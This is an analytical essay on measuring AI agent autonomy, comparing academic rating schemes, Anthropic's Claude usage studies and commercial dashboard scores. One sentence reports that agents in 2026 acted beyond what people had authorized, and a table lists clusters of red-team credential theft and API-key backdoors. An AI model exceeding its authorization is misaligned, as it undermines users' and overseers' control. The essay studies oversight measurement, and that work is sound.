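They acknowledge that code can't reveal behaviour that appears only in use, or how an agent adjusts when users respond to it. They left the comparison of code ratings with running agents to later work. The study shows that people can apply the ratings with moderate consistency, but it provides no convergent or outcome evidence.

### How a total confuses access with independence

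Cihon and colleagues rate each application on five attributes and do not add up the ratings. A buyer or regulator who wants one number would be tempted to add them. The totals below, which Cihon and colleagues did not calculate, come from scoring the lower level as 1, the middle as 2 and the higher as 3, and weighting the attributes equally.

| Attribute | GPT-Academic | AutoTx |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3 | 2 |
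| Environment | 3 | 2 |
| Orchestration | 3 | 2 |
| Human-in-the-loop | 1 | 3 |
| Observability | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **11** |

GPT-Academic scores as more autonomous than AutoTx, even though it always consults its user and AutoTx never does. It gains two points over AutoTx for wider access (actions and environment) and one for orchestration, but loses two for consulting its user. If the scores for actions and environment were excluded, AutoTx would lead by 7 to 6.

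The point for orchestration is also doubtful. GPT-Academic receives it because nothing limits how long its agents can exchange messages, but that matters much less if they have to wait for a person after every step. Cihon and colleagues recognize such dependencies and suggest that later versions of the levels should reflect them.

An agent's total can rise even if it works without people exactly as much as before. If the developers of AutoTx, which consults nobody, let it run any code and took it out of its container, its total would rise from 11 to 13. GPT-Academic's total would also rise by two points, from 12 to 14, if it stopped consulting its user altogether. The sum counts wider access and the complete removal of the user as equal increases in autonomy, so reading it as a measure of independence confuses independence with authority.

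There is still a good case for including impact if the purpose is to assess risk, the first use that Cihon and colleagues give for measuring autonomy. An agent that works entirely alone can do little harm if it has only a few safe tools and a sealed environment. GPT-Academic has unrestricted access to the machine and the internet, so a single unread approval could cause serious harm. A security reviewer with time for only one of the two applications might reasonably choose GPT-Academic, and the 12 to 11 ranking would be right for that purpose.

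A simple sum is nevertheless a poor risk score, because low scores on some items can offset high scores on others, as they did when the thermostat tied with the rescue robot. An imaginary system that can only converse, in a constrained environment, but has no limit on its exchanges, never consults anyone and keeps no logs would total 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11, the same as AutoTx. Reporting impact and oversight separately avoids this problem. A higher oversight score means less oversight. GPT-Academic then scores 6 out of 6 for impact and 6 out of 9 for oversight, while AutoTx scores 4 and 7.

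### The user's role as a measure

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". Each of their five levels corresponds to a role for the user, and the scale does not include access.

- **L1, operator.** The user plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- **L2, collaborator.** The user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
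- **L3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
- **L4, approver.** The agent involves the user only when it can't proceed alone, for example because it needs a password or has to get a consequential action signed off.
- **L5, observer.** The user can watch the agent's activity and switch it off, and has no other means of involvement.

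A single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, illustrates the levels. The model, tools and computer stay the same throughout. At L2 the user edits the agent's plan directly, while at L3 the user has to ask the agent to revise it. The L4 agent displays its plan without asking for comments, and the L5 agent rewrites its own plan as it works and delivers a finished report.

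The example supports their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a much weaker one run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in their examples depends mostly on tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. This distinction is close to the one between authority and independence. On this scale, AutoTx should rank above GPT-Academic.

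Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, so a correlation between the two would not refute their definition.

The levels describe how independent the developer intended the agent to be. A user at L4 who approves everything without looking is in effect an observer, and Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open problems of that level. Their definition of a user also includes other AI agents, so the level measures independence from people only when the user is a person. An agent that consults another AI agent after every step would count as having low autonomy even if no person had seen its work for a month.

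Some designs fall between the roles because each role combines what the user does with how often they do it, and these usually, but not always, change together. The production agent from the earlier example plans its own work, unlike an L1 agent, but waits for an engineer to approve each step. The engineer's role as approver suggests L4, but needing approval at every step suggests a much lower level.

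### Testing a level with a person on standby

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body would test that claim with its own private evaluations. Any change to the agent's specifications or environment would require a renewal, though minor updates could go through faster.

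They consider code inspection useful only as a preliminary step in testing, because it misses how users and agents interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation" instead, in which evaluators choose a success threshold and first run the agent on the tasks without a user. If the agent reaches the threshold, it is L5. Otherwise, a standby user begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting, then by giving L3-style advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. Evaluators then use logs or diaries of this assistance to assign the level.

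The procedure that Feng and colleagues sketch makes an agent's level depend on what it can finish and how hard the tasks are, which they set out to separate from autonomy. Suppose the threshold is an 80% completion rate. An agent that completes 90% of a set of form-filling tasks alone rates L5. If the same agent completes 40% of a set of research tasks alone, 60% with approvals and 85% after a user comments on its plans, it rates L3, even though its developers changed nothing between the two tests.

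Another problem is that the evaluation identifies the least help an agent needs to succeed, while a certificate is supposed to cap how independently the agent operates. If left alone with the research tasks, the agent in this example may finish all of them but get 60% wrong. It would then be operating at L5 despite a test result of L3, which is the case a safety reviewer would most want a certificate to exclude. A log of when the agent stopped to ask for help, whether or not it succeeded at the task, would be better evidence of how independently it works.

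Feng and colleagues themselves give a reason not to treat a one-level difference as a difference in risk. An L5 agent might earn money entirely alone, while an L4 agent fails without a user. They argue that if the L4 agent lacks only a single approval, the two pose similar risks.

### Thirty products rated from public information

Kevin Feng also co-wrote *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the largest application of these levels described so far. It records 45 fields of information on each of 30 widely used products as they stood on 31 December 2025. One field is autonomy level, and others cover approval requirements, monitoring and ways to stop the agent.

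Seven of the paper's authors filled in the fields from documentation, websites, published papers, demonstration videos and similar public material. They opened accounts and looked at the interfaces where they could, but ran no experiments. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. For platforms on which customers build agents, they rated the most capable agent a customer could readily configure.

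Each annotator took a set of fields across all the products, which should make comparisons between products more consistent, but one person's idea of where L4 ends may affect every product's rating. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields by discussion. This rate, under 3%, does not measure inter-rater agreement as the kappas for AutoGen do, because checking an existing entry is easier than rating a product from scratch. Many of the fields are also simple facts, such as a company's legal name. The team asked every developer for corrections, and developers gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 products.

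The main result on the AI Agent Index website is that autonomy levels differ by category of agent. Chat agents are at L1 to L3 and browser agents are at L4 to L5. Enterprise agents, which companies build to automate their own work, are at L1 to L2 while a user designs them and at L3 to L5 once they are running. The pattern is less clear for individual products.

| Product | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
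| ChatGPT Agent | L2–L4 | The user can take over, but the agent sometimes proceeds if the user doesn't answer |
| Claude Code | L1–L4 | It resembles a simple chatbot in plan mode and works through many steps when approval is automatic |
| Perplexity Comet | L4–L5 | The annotators saw no request for approval |
| Browser Use | L5 | They saw no way to interact beyond assigning the task |
| HubSpot Breeze | L1–L3 in design, L5 deployed | Events can trigger it to work without approval |

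ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code both belong to the chat category and reach L4, so the category ranges are best read as typical values. The ranges also describe a selected group, because Staufer and colleagues included only products that had at least intermediate autonomy (equivalent to L2) and could reliably make three or more tool calls on their own.

A developer who uses Claude Code in plan mode supervises it very differently from a colleague who has switched on automatic approval. The Index correctly records both possibilities by giving the product a range, but it can't record how many people work each way. Two products with the same range may therefore differ greatly in how independently they operate in practice.

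Under the most-capable rule, HubSpot's Breeze earns an L5 because customers can set up background workflows that run without approval, although the platform requires approval for actions by default. A buyer who keeps the default would get a less independent agent than the rating suggests. Breeze also acts mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, so it may be highly independent but have fairly narrow authority. The user-role scale keeps independence and authority separate, which is an advantage over the summed AutoGen ratings.

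### When nobody has seen the agent ask

Ratings near the top of the scale often depend on what annotators did not find. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry leaves the choice between L4 and L5 open because the annotators had found no case in which the browser asked for approval. It may never ask, or it may ask at a payment page that nobody reached. A test purchase might have settled the question, but the Index's method excluded experiments.

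Staufer and colleagues write in their paper that Comet proceeds autonomously once a user has started it, with no way for the user to get involved during the task. But according to Comet's entry in the AI Agent Index, the user can pause or stop it at any time. The paper also calls Comet's L4 to L5 rating the highest autonomy in the Index, although the *Browser Use* entry rates that product L5.

The annotators likewise justified the L5 for Browser Use by saying they had not seen any way for the user to interact with the agent before or during a task. Here, too, the user can pause or stop the agent. That is roughly compatible with L5, which permits an emergency off-switch, but a pause that lets the user redirect the work would not be. Browser Use's framework is open source, so a rater could have checked the code for such controls. Applying both methods to the seven indexed products with open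 frameworks would be an easy way to test whether the methods agree.

The paper supports its headline claim that browser agents offer little opportunity to intervene with two examples, Comet and Browser Use, out of the five browser agents it counts. The website lists Browser Use under enterprise agents, which leaves Comet as the only example. Two of the other browser agents, ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon, offer a "watch mode" that lets users oversee critical actions.

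Documentation is more reliable for controls that developers describe. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry assigns L2 because the user can take control and hand it back, L3 because the agent can ask for feedback, and L4 because it sometimes continues without an answer. The entry also records that some tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart, need the user's input. Anyone can check these statements against OpenAI's pages. They are good evidence of what the product permits, but weak evidence of how often users intervene or how carefully they read what they approve.

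There is less public evidence about behaviour. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" and finds that only four disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than its underlying model. Those four include ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, whose ranges begin at L2 and L1, so the count presumably uses the top of each range. For the other nine, outsiders have no published safety test of the agent to compare with its rated level. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had acted beyond what people had authorized, so an agent's permissions do not reliably limit its behaviour.

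## Anthropic's model-judged autonomy scores for tool calls

Records of agents at work show what agents and their users did, which source code and documentation can't. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, studied such records in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, notes that most evaluations of autonomy instead rely on capability benchmarks, which are insufficient by themselves.

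Anthropic used data from its public API, through which customers connect their own software to Claude, and from its coding agent, Claude Code. The API data covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it studied individual tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email). In Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions. The autonomy scores come from the API data, and the figures on approvals, interruptions and working time come from Claude Code.

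### One rating for each tool call

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents running on Claude, and had Claude rate each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and a 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions, and high autonomy means it operates independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the ratings in each. The table gives some of the clusters with the highest average risk or autonomy.

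| Cluster | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team privilege escalation and credential theft | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Backdoors that steal API keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Routine system health monitoring | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trading | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patient records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

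Scoring risk separately from autonomy avoids the main fault of the summed AutoGen ratings, in which wider access raised the total. Health monitoring, for example, can score 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk.

The autonomy score is a single holistic rating, not a sum of indicators. Readers who think the AutoGen total gives too much weight to access can recalculate it with different weights. They cannot do this with a holistic 8.0, because it has no stated weights and Claude may have weighed things differently from one call to the next. Anthropic deliberately set no rigid criteria for each level so that Claude could use its general judgment to consider factors the researchers had not anticipated. The company accepts that this makes the scores better for comparing actions than for interpreting any single score, and it calls them "comparative indicators". An 8 does not mean that the agent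 made 80% of the decisions, or that it was twice as autonomous as an agent with a 4.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) also uses a language model to rate autonomy, but with written criteria. Its five levels run from "Did Not Complete" to "Autonomous Completion". The model is instructed not to penalize questions about essential information that the agent could not have known, and it receives the expected workflow and a count of interventions. The scale mixes capability with independence, since an agent that works alone for an hour and fails would get a 1, the lowest level. Anthropic's ratings may contain a similar mixture, but it would be harder to detect without written criteria.

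A cluster's average doesn't show how its scores are spread, since an average of 8.0 could come from calls that all scored 8 or from calls split evenly between 6 and 10. The researchers also sampled calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that makes 200 edits is 100 times as likely to supply any given call in the sample as an agent that makes two. The results therefore describe the total volume of agent activity, nearly half of which was software engineering, rather than the typical deployment.

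### Two meanings in one definition

Anthropic says it uses "autonomy" somewhat informally to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. It describes a highly autonomous agent as one that chooses its actions and methods with little or no human involvement. This definition combines two properties, making one's own decisions and working without people, and an agent can have either one without the other.

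Health monitoring is probably a case of this. The cluster consists of "heartbeat" checks, which software typically starts at regular intervals. Nobody has to be present, but the agent may do little more than compare status values with fixed limits, and a developer may have directed every step in advance by writing the list of things to check. Yet the cluster's score of 8.0 is higher than the 7.7 for cryptocurrency trading and close to the 8.3 for privilege escalation, where an agent presumably has to choose among many lines of attack. The cluster names don't show how many decisions the agents made, and some monitoring agents may diagnose faults by themselves. Still, Claude plausibly scored monitoring and meeting reminders high because it gave a lot of weight to the absence of people.

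The opposite case is an agent that makes many decisions as it designs a whole program, while its user watches and comments throughout. One careful rater could give it a 3 and another an 8, and both would be following the definition.

The same ambiguity affects how to count an agent's questions. Anthropic writes that Claude limits its own autonomy when it stops to consult the user, but adds in a footnote that stopping to ask is a form of agency. Each question lowers autonomy in the sense of working without people, but choosing when to ask is part of autonomy in the sense of making one's own decisions.

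Anthropic could check which meaning its scores mostly reflect, because it also had Claude classify whether a person was involved in each call. If nearly all calls with nobody involved score high, even those that required few decisions, the score mostly measures the absence of people.

### What the tool-call records leave out

Claude could rate a call only from its context, such as the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. It could not see whether one of the customer's employees later reviewed the output in separate software. An agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve could therefore look like one that issues refunds alone.

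The records also don't distinguish live work from tests. Anthropic could not determine whether the cryptocurrency trades took place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. The cluster with the highest autonomy score, 8.3, is a red-team cluster and, judging by its name, consists of staged attacks meant to find weaknesses. Its score may reflect how people set up security tests more than how much independence companies give their agents.

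Claude also made the opposite error. When the researchers checked its classifications by hand, its reports of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Records often contain text by a person who isn't steering the agent, such as a message that the agent is moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Claude found a person in the loop in 73% of calls, and at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, in 80%. The 73% is an upper bound only on involvement that appears in the records, so the real figure could be higher if people also reviewed calls without leaving a record.

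These errors weaken even the comparisons for which Anthropic recommends the scores. A comparison is safe if the errors are about equally large on both sides, but here they probably aren't. A moderation agent, whose records are full of human text, may score too low, while the refund agent scores too high. The moderation agent could then be more autonomous than the refund agent despite scoring lower.

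The same caution applies to the finding that people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Claude may also have wrongly reported human involvement more often on simple tasks, in which case part of the 20-point gap is a rating error.

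Anthropic put the prompts and validation details in a separate appendix. According to the main text, the company validated the classifications against internal data where possible, and privacy rules kept it from inspecting the customer data by hand. The main text describes the errors about human involvement in words and gives no kappa or correlation for the autonomy scores.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, checked a language model's judgments numerically in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). One of its researchers had the model estimate how long a coding agent's work would have taken a person, and compared the answers with 34 estimates by staff. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, and the model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones. The estimates are therefore useful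 for ranking tasks but too rough for recording exact hours. Time estimates are easier to validate than autonomy scores because the time a person takes can be measured.

### A rating of delegated decisions

Five weeks before the tool-call study, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) defined autonomy more narrowly, as how far users delegated decision-making to Claude. Claude rated almost a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, on a scale from 1 to 5. The report distinguishes autonomy from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, because the user hands it over with little back-and-forth, but scores low for autonomy because it requires few decisions.

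By that reasoning, a routine health check should also score low, yet the tool-call study gave health checks 8.0 out of 10. Both studies come from Anthropic and had Claude assign the ratings, but they could place the same activity near opposite ends of the scale.

Appel and colleagues found that 64% of API use was "directive", meaning that the user hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth, compared with 32% of Claude.ai use. The narrower definition helps explain why Claude.ai users still gave Claude more autonomy on average. A program that sends Claude thousands of emails to sort hands over the whole job but leaves Claude little to decide. Part of the difference may instead come from the data, because API records were single requests and responses, while Claude.ai records could include a whole conversation.

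The average rating on Claude.ai was 3.4. Software development and personal life management both averaged about 3.5, even though Claude estimated that the software requests would take a person 3.3 hours and the personal ones 1.8, and judged 61% of the software requests and 78% of the personal ones successful. This is weak discriminant evidence, suggesting that the autonomy rating doesn't simply follow a task's difficulty or success. The similar averages could also mean that Claude gives most conversations a 3 or a 4, so the scale separates them poorly.

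Appel and colleagues tested mainly for "directional accuracy", meaning that conversations with more autonomy should tend to get higher ratings, even if an individual 4 should have been a 3. For Claude.ai, they compared Claude's ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts that users had submitted with feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They found that the autonomy rating improved substantially when Claude reasoned step by step before answering. They acknowledge that neither dataset fully represents real use. Comparison with one researcher also can't show how much people agree with one another about autonomy, and that level of agreement limits how informative Claude's agreement with any one person is.

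Anthropic compared two other ratings with outside data. Claude's estimates of the education needed to understand a request correlated with the education of workers in the matching occupations, and its time estimates correlated with the time that software tasks actually took. Anthropic cites no similar benchmark for autonomy. It thinks the strongest validation would be if the ratings captured differences in labour market outcomes, which would be outcome evidence in the full sense.

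Anthropic's March 2026 update of the rating, *Learning curves*, reported that users were granting slightly more autonomy while their tasks had become somewhat simpler. The average rose from 3.38 in November 2025 to 3.41 in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. With about a million conversations in each sample, a change of 0.03 is statistically significant but tiny on a five-point scale. Personal use also grew from 35% to 42% of conversations over the same period, so the average could have risen without anyone delegating more on the same task. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) changed the sampling and reported results separately for chat and for Cowork, an agent product, so later averages may not be comparable with these two.

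*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) comes closer to resolving the double meaning because it measures who makes the decisions separately from how long Claude works without a prompt. A model listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions after each prompt on average. That average was about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, so Claude tended to work longer without a prompt when it made more of the decisions.

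Merging the two decision shares would bring back the weighting problem, because the result would depend on how many decisions of each kind a session contained. Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions and 80% of the execution decisions. At those rates, its overall share would be 55% in a session with ten decisions of each kind. In a session with five planning and 45 execution decisions, it would be 75%, although Claude would have no more say in what to build.

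Anthropic checked some of these classifications against telemetry, the data that Claude Code records automatically. Of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code, more than 90% had code changes in the telemetry. This supports the labels for types of work, but telemetry can't confirm who made a decision.

### Long turns and short ones

Anthropic measured turn length, which requires no judge, as the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed near 45 seconds, so an autonomy score based on it would have shown little change. Nearly every other percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

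Jellyfish Research, in *AI Agent Autonomy*, found a similar pattern in separate Claude Code data. The median session lasted about a minute, and the longest 0.1% ran for more than an hour. These sessions can contain several turns, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because faster models finish the same work sooner. One of its models has a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating output, that mode would cut it to 18 minutes, with no change in what the agent did or how closely anyone supervised it. Delays lengthen turns. About 17% of user interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, so some long turns probably include time when nothing useful was happening.

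The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that greater capability was not the only cause, and that users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because gradual switching to new models would smooth out a jump. Anthropic also contrasts turn length with METR's time horizon, a capability measure based on how long tasks take people, but says the two are not directly comparable.

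After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and new users give the agent less freedom. If so, a score based on turn length would have fallen even if no existing user had begun to supervise more closely.

### Approvals and interruptions in one number

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

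Suppose a company wants one score for independence. It adds the percentage of sessions with automatic approval, since fewer approvals mean more independence, and subtracts the percentage of turns with an interruption:

S = A − wI

A is the automatic approval rate, I is the interruption rate and w is the weight on interruptions. The company might choose a large w because an interruption is an actual intervention, while automatic approval is only a setting. Taking 40% as the automatic approval rate for experienced users gives the following scores.

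| Weight w | New users | Experienced users | Apparent change in independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 40 − 9 = 31 | Doubles |
| 5 | 20 − 25 = −5 | 40 − 45 = −5 | None |
| 6 | 20 − 30 = −10 | 40 − 54 = −14 | Falls |

The weight determines whether independence appears to rise, stay the same or fall. One rate is per session and the other is per turn, so there is no natural choice of weight.

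Anthropic also thinks users changed how they supervise agents, but no version of the score shows this. New users tend to check each action before it happens, so they can refuse it and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users more often let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Whether a company should worry about this depends on the work. Stepping in late is useless if the agent has already deleted the customer database, but fine if it has written a draft that the user can edit.

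Approvals became rarer while interruptions became more frequent, which also counts against a reflective reading of independence. Under that reading, both should become rarer together.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Only some interruptions show a watchful user catching a mistake. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 7% came from users who had received enough help to continue on their own.

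Part of the trend may also come from heavy users having been more willing to use automatic approval from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. The two curves are also separate, so they don't show that the extra interruptions took place in sessions with automatic approval. Following the same users over time, and comparing their interruptions with automatic approval on and off, would answer both questions.

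The agent's own questions are another indicator, consistent with the recommendation in *Defining AI Agents* to measure how much user involvement an agent requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Lowering an independence score for each question would make sense because questions bring a person back into the work, but a buyer who preferred the higher score might then choose an agent that guesses when it should ask.

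### Scoring a deployment instead of a model

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy agents have in practice. The model affects it by stopping to ask questions, the user by choosing how to supervise, and the product through defaults such as required approval. The approval data suggest that users keep changing an agent's autonomy long after the developer has finished, whereas Feng and colleagues described autonomy as the developer's design decision. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* makes the related safety point that a well-trained model can still cause trouble if the surrounding software is badly configured, a tool permits too much or the environment is exposed.

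Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions offers some evidence that the user plays a part in this. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for the type of work, the value of the task, the model family and other factors. However, Claude rated the users' expertise, partly by how precisely they worded their requests.

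Much of a model's independence therefore depends on factors other than the model, so an autonomy score is incomplete unless it also specifies the product, its settings, the users and the period. For example, between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models improved over those months, but the product also changed and the staff gained practice, so the fall can't be credited to the models alone.

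A company could isolate the model's contribution by randomly assigning two models to the same group of users, with the same product and settings, and counting interventions for each. Any difference beyond chance would be due to the models, but the result would apply only to that product and those users. If the product required approval for every action, the same two models might show no difference.

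## Three product metrics with the same name

Companies that pay for coding agents can already put an autonomy score on a dashboard. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score*, VirtusLab's *Agent Autonomy Score* and AX Metrics' *Autonomy Score* are all meant for software teams, but they have little in common apart from the name. Their formulas are public, so readers can recalculate the scores, which they can't do with Anthropic's holistic ratings of tool calls.

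### What each formula counts

GitKraken, which makes tools for software developers, scores each developer over a chosen period:

Score = min(I / P90, 1) × 100 × M

I is the developer's "intensity", an aggregate of tool results from Claude Code and OpenAI Codex sessions in which the agent used at least ten tools. P90 is the 90th percentile of intensity among the organization's active developers, and M is a "Maturity Factor" that the organization can set and that defaults to 0.75. At the default, a developer at or above the 90th percentile gets the maximum score of 75.

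GitKraken describes the threshold both as ten or more tool calls and as ten distinct tools. These are very different thresholds, since an agent that reads twelve files makes twelve calls with one tool. If the threshold refers to calls, it is probably low. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2 million tool calls across almost 18,000 coding sessions collected from open-source developers. The average is about 110 calls per session, although a few very long sessions may account for much of it.

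GitKraken's formula doesn't include human approvals or corrections. A developer who checks each of an agent's 50 tool calls gets the same credit as one who checks none of them. The score is also relative. If every developer doubles their intensity, the 90th percentile doubles too and nobody's score changes. Yet GitKraken charts the score over time to show how far an organization has adopted agents.

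VirtusLab, a software consultancy, scores tasks:

Score = tasks completed without human intervention / tasks assigned × 100

A task runs from its assignment until the team merges the agent's code into the shared codebase. Interventions, which developers record themselves, include answering the agent's questions, editing its code, fixing a failed test for it, restarting the automated tests and revising the task partway through. A task the agent never finishes also lowers the score, so the score mixes capability with independence.

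VirtusLab recommends counting only unplanned interventions, because some decisions, such as those about security architecture, should involve a person. This is sensible, but it changes what the score means. The production agent in the earlier example, which waits for an engineer to approve every step, could score 100% if the company classified those approvals as planned checkpoints. VirtusLab also leaves it unclear whether code review counts as an intervention. It omits code review from its suggested list of interventions, but describes an autonomous task as one where no human touches the workflow.

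AX Metrics uses a ratio:

Score = assistant messages / human messages

AX Metrics scores each pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before merging. It divides the total number of assistant messages by the total number of human messages across all the Claude Code sessions linked to the pull request. It scores single sessions instead on a developer's personal dashboard, and the two versions can differ a lot. Suppose a pull request has one session with 40 assistant messages and 2 human ones, and another with 8 of each. The sessions score 20 and 1, an average of 10.5, but the pull request scores 48/10 = 4.8.

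### One task scored three ways

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a login error. The agent makes 12 tool calls and sends 30 messages. The developer sends three messages: the request, a further detail, and a correction when the agent changes the wrong file. The team then merges the fix.

GitKraken counts the session as agentic if the threshold refers to tool calls, but probably not if it refers to distinct tools. The session has no score of its own, because a developer's score also depends on their other sessions and on colleagues. If intensity is a simple count of tool results and the 90th percentile is 240, these 12 calls add 12/240 × 100 × 0.75 = 3.75 points to the score of a developer below the cap.

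The task fails VirtusLab's test because the correction is an intervention. An hour of debugging would have had the same effect on the score, which is why VirtusLab suggests recording how long interventions take. AX Metrics gives the task a score of 30/3 = 10, and the correction counts no more than the original request. A further message from the developer saying thank you would have lowered the score to about 7.5.

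Now suppose a scheduled job starts the agent overnight. The agent makes the same number of calls and sends the same number of messages, nobody writes to it, and the team merges its work unchanged.

| Metric | Three human messages | No human messages |
|---|---|---|
| GitKraken | Agentic, if the threshold means calls | Agentic, if the threshold means calls |
| VirtusLab | Fails | Passes |
| AX Metrics | 10 | No value |

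AX Metrics returns no value because the formula would divide by zero. If the log recorded the scheduled prompt as a human message, the score would be 30. If the unattended session and the first session belonged to the same pull request, the unattended session's messages would count, and the pull request would score 60/3 = 20.

Missing values can lower a team's average even when its agent works alone more often. Suppose four pull requests score 4, 6, 14 and 16, an average of 10. The team then lets the agent handle work like the last two with no human messages. If the dashboard leaves out the missing scores for that work, the average falls to 5. Dividing human messages by assistant messages would avoid this, because an unattended session would score 0 and stay in the average.

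### The jingle fallacy

In psychology, the "jingle fallacy" is the mistake of assuming that measures capture the same thing because they have the same name. Lilienfeld (2020) traces the idea to Thorndike in 1904. Shared names are common, and *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes* counts 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale" in a single database. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* describes two widely used reading comprehension tests whose scores correlated at 0.21 in one study and 0.15 in another. At 0.21, the tests share about 4% of their variance, so a reader's score on one poorly predicts their score on the other.

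The autonomy scores would be just as easy to misread. VirtusLab and GitKraken scores can't be converted into each other. A VirtusLab score of 60 means that the agent finished 60% of its tasks without an intervention, while a GitKraken score of 60 means, at the default setting, that a developer's intensity was 80% of the organization's 90th percentile.

High tool use and frequent correction can also occur together. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, each prompt led to about nine tool calls on average. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. These are overall averages, so they don't show whether the sessions with the most tool calls also had the most corrections.

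Comparing the three scores first requires convergent evidence that they rank the same developers similarly over the same months. Even then, GitKraken's and AX Metrics' scores might agree only because both tend to rise with the amount of work an agent does. The comparison should therefore hold task length constant and include an outside measure of independence, such as the minutes developers spend supervising the agent. *Extrinsic Convergent Validity Evidence to Prevent Jingle and Jangle Fallacies* (Gonzalez, MacKinnon and Muniz, 2021) discusses this use of outside measures.

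Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends predicting both the direction of each measure's correlation with an outside variable and which measure's correlation will be stronger. For example, if GitKraken's score mostly measures activity, it should correlate more strongly with spending on agents than VirtusLab's does, and less strongly with supervision time. Such tests need large samples. In Blötner's example, 500 people were too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.10 from one of 0.20, but 950 were enough. Few software teams are that large, but a vendor could pool data from many customers. Researchers could also compute approximate versions of all three scores from the SWE-chat data, which link prompts and tool calls to committed code and label users' corrections.

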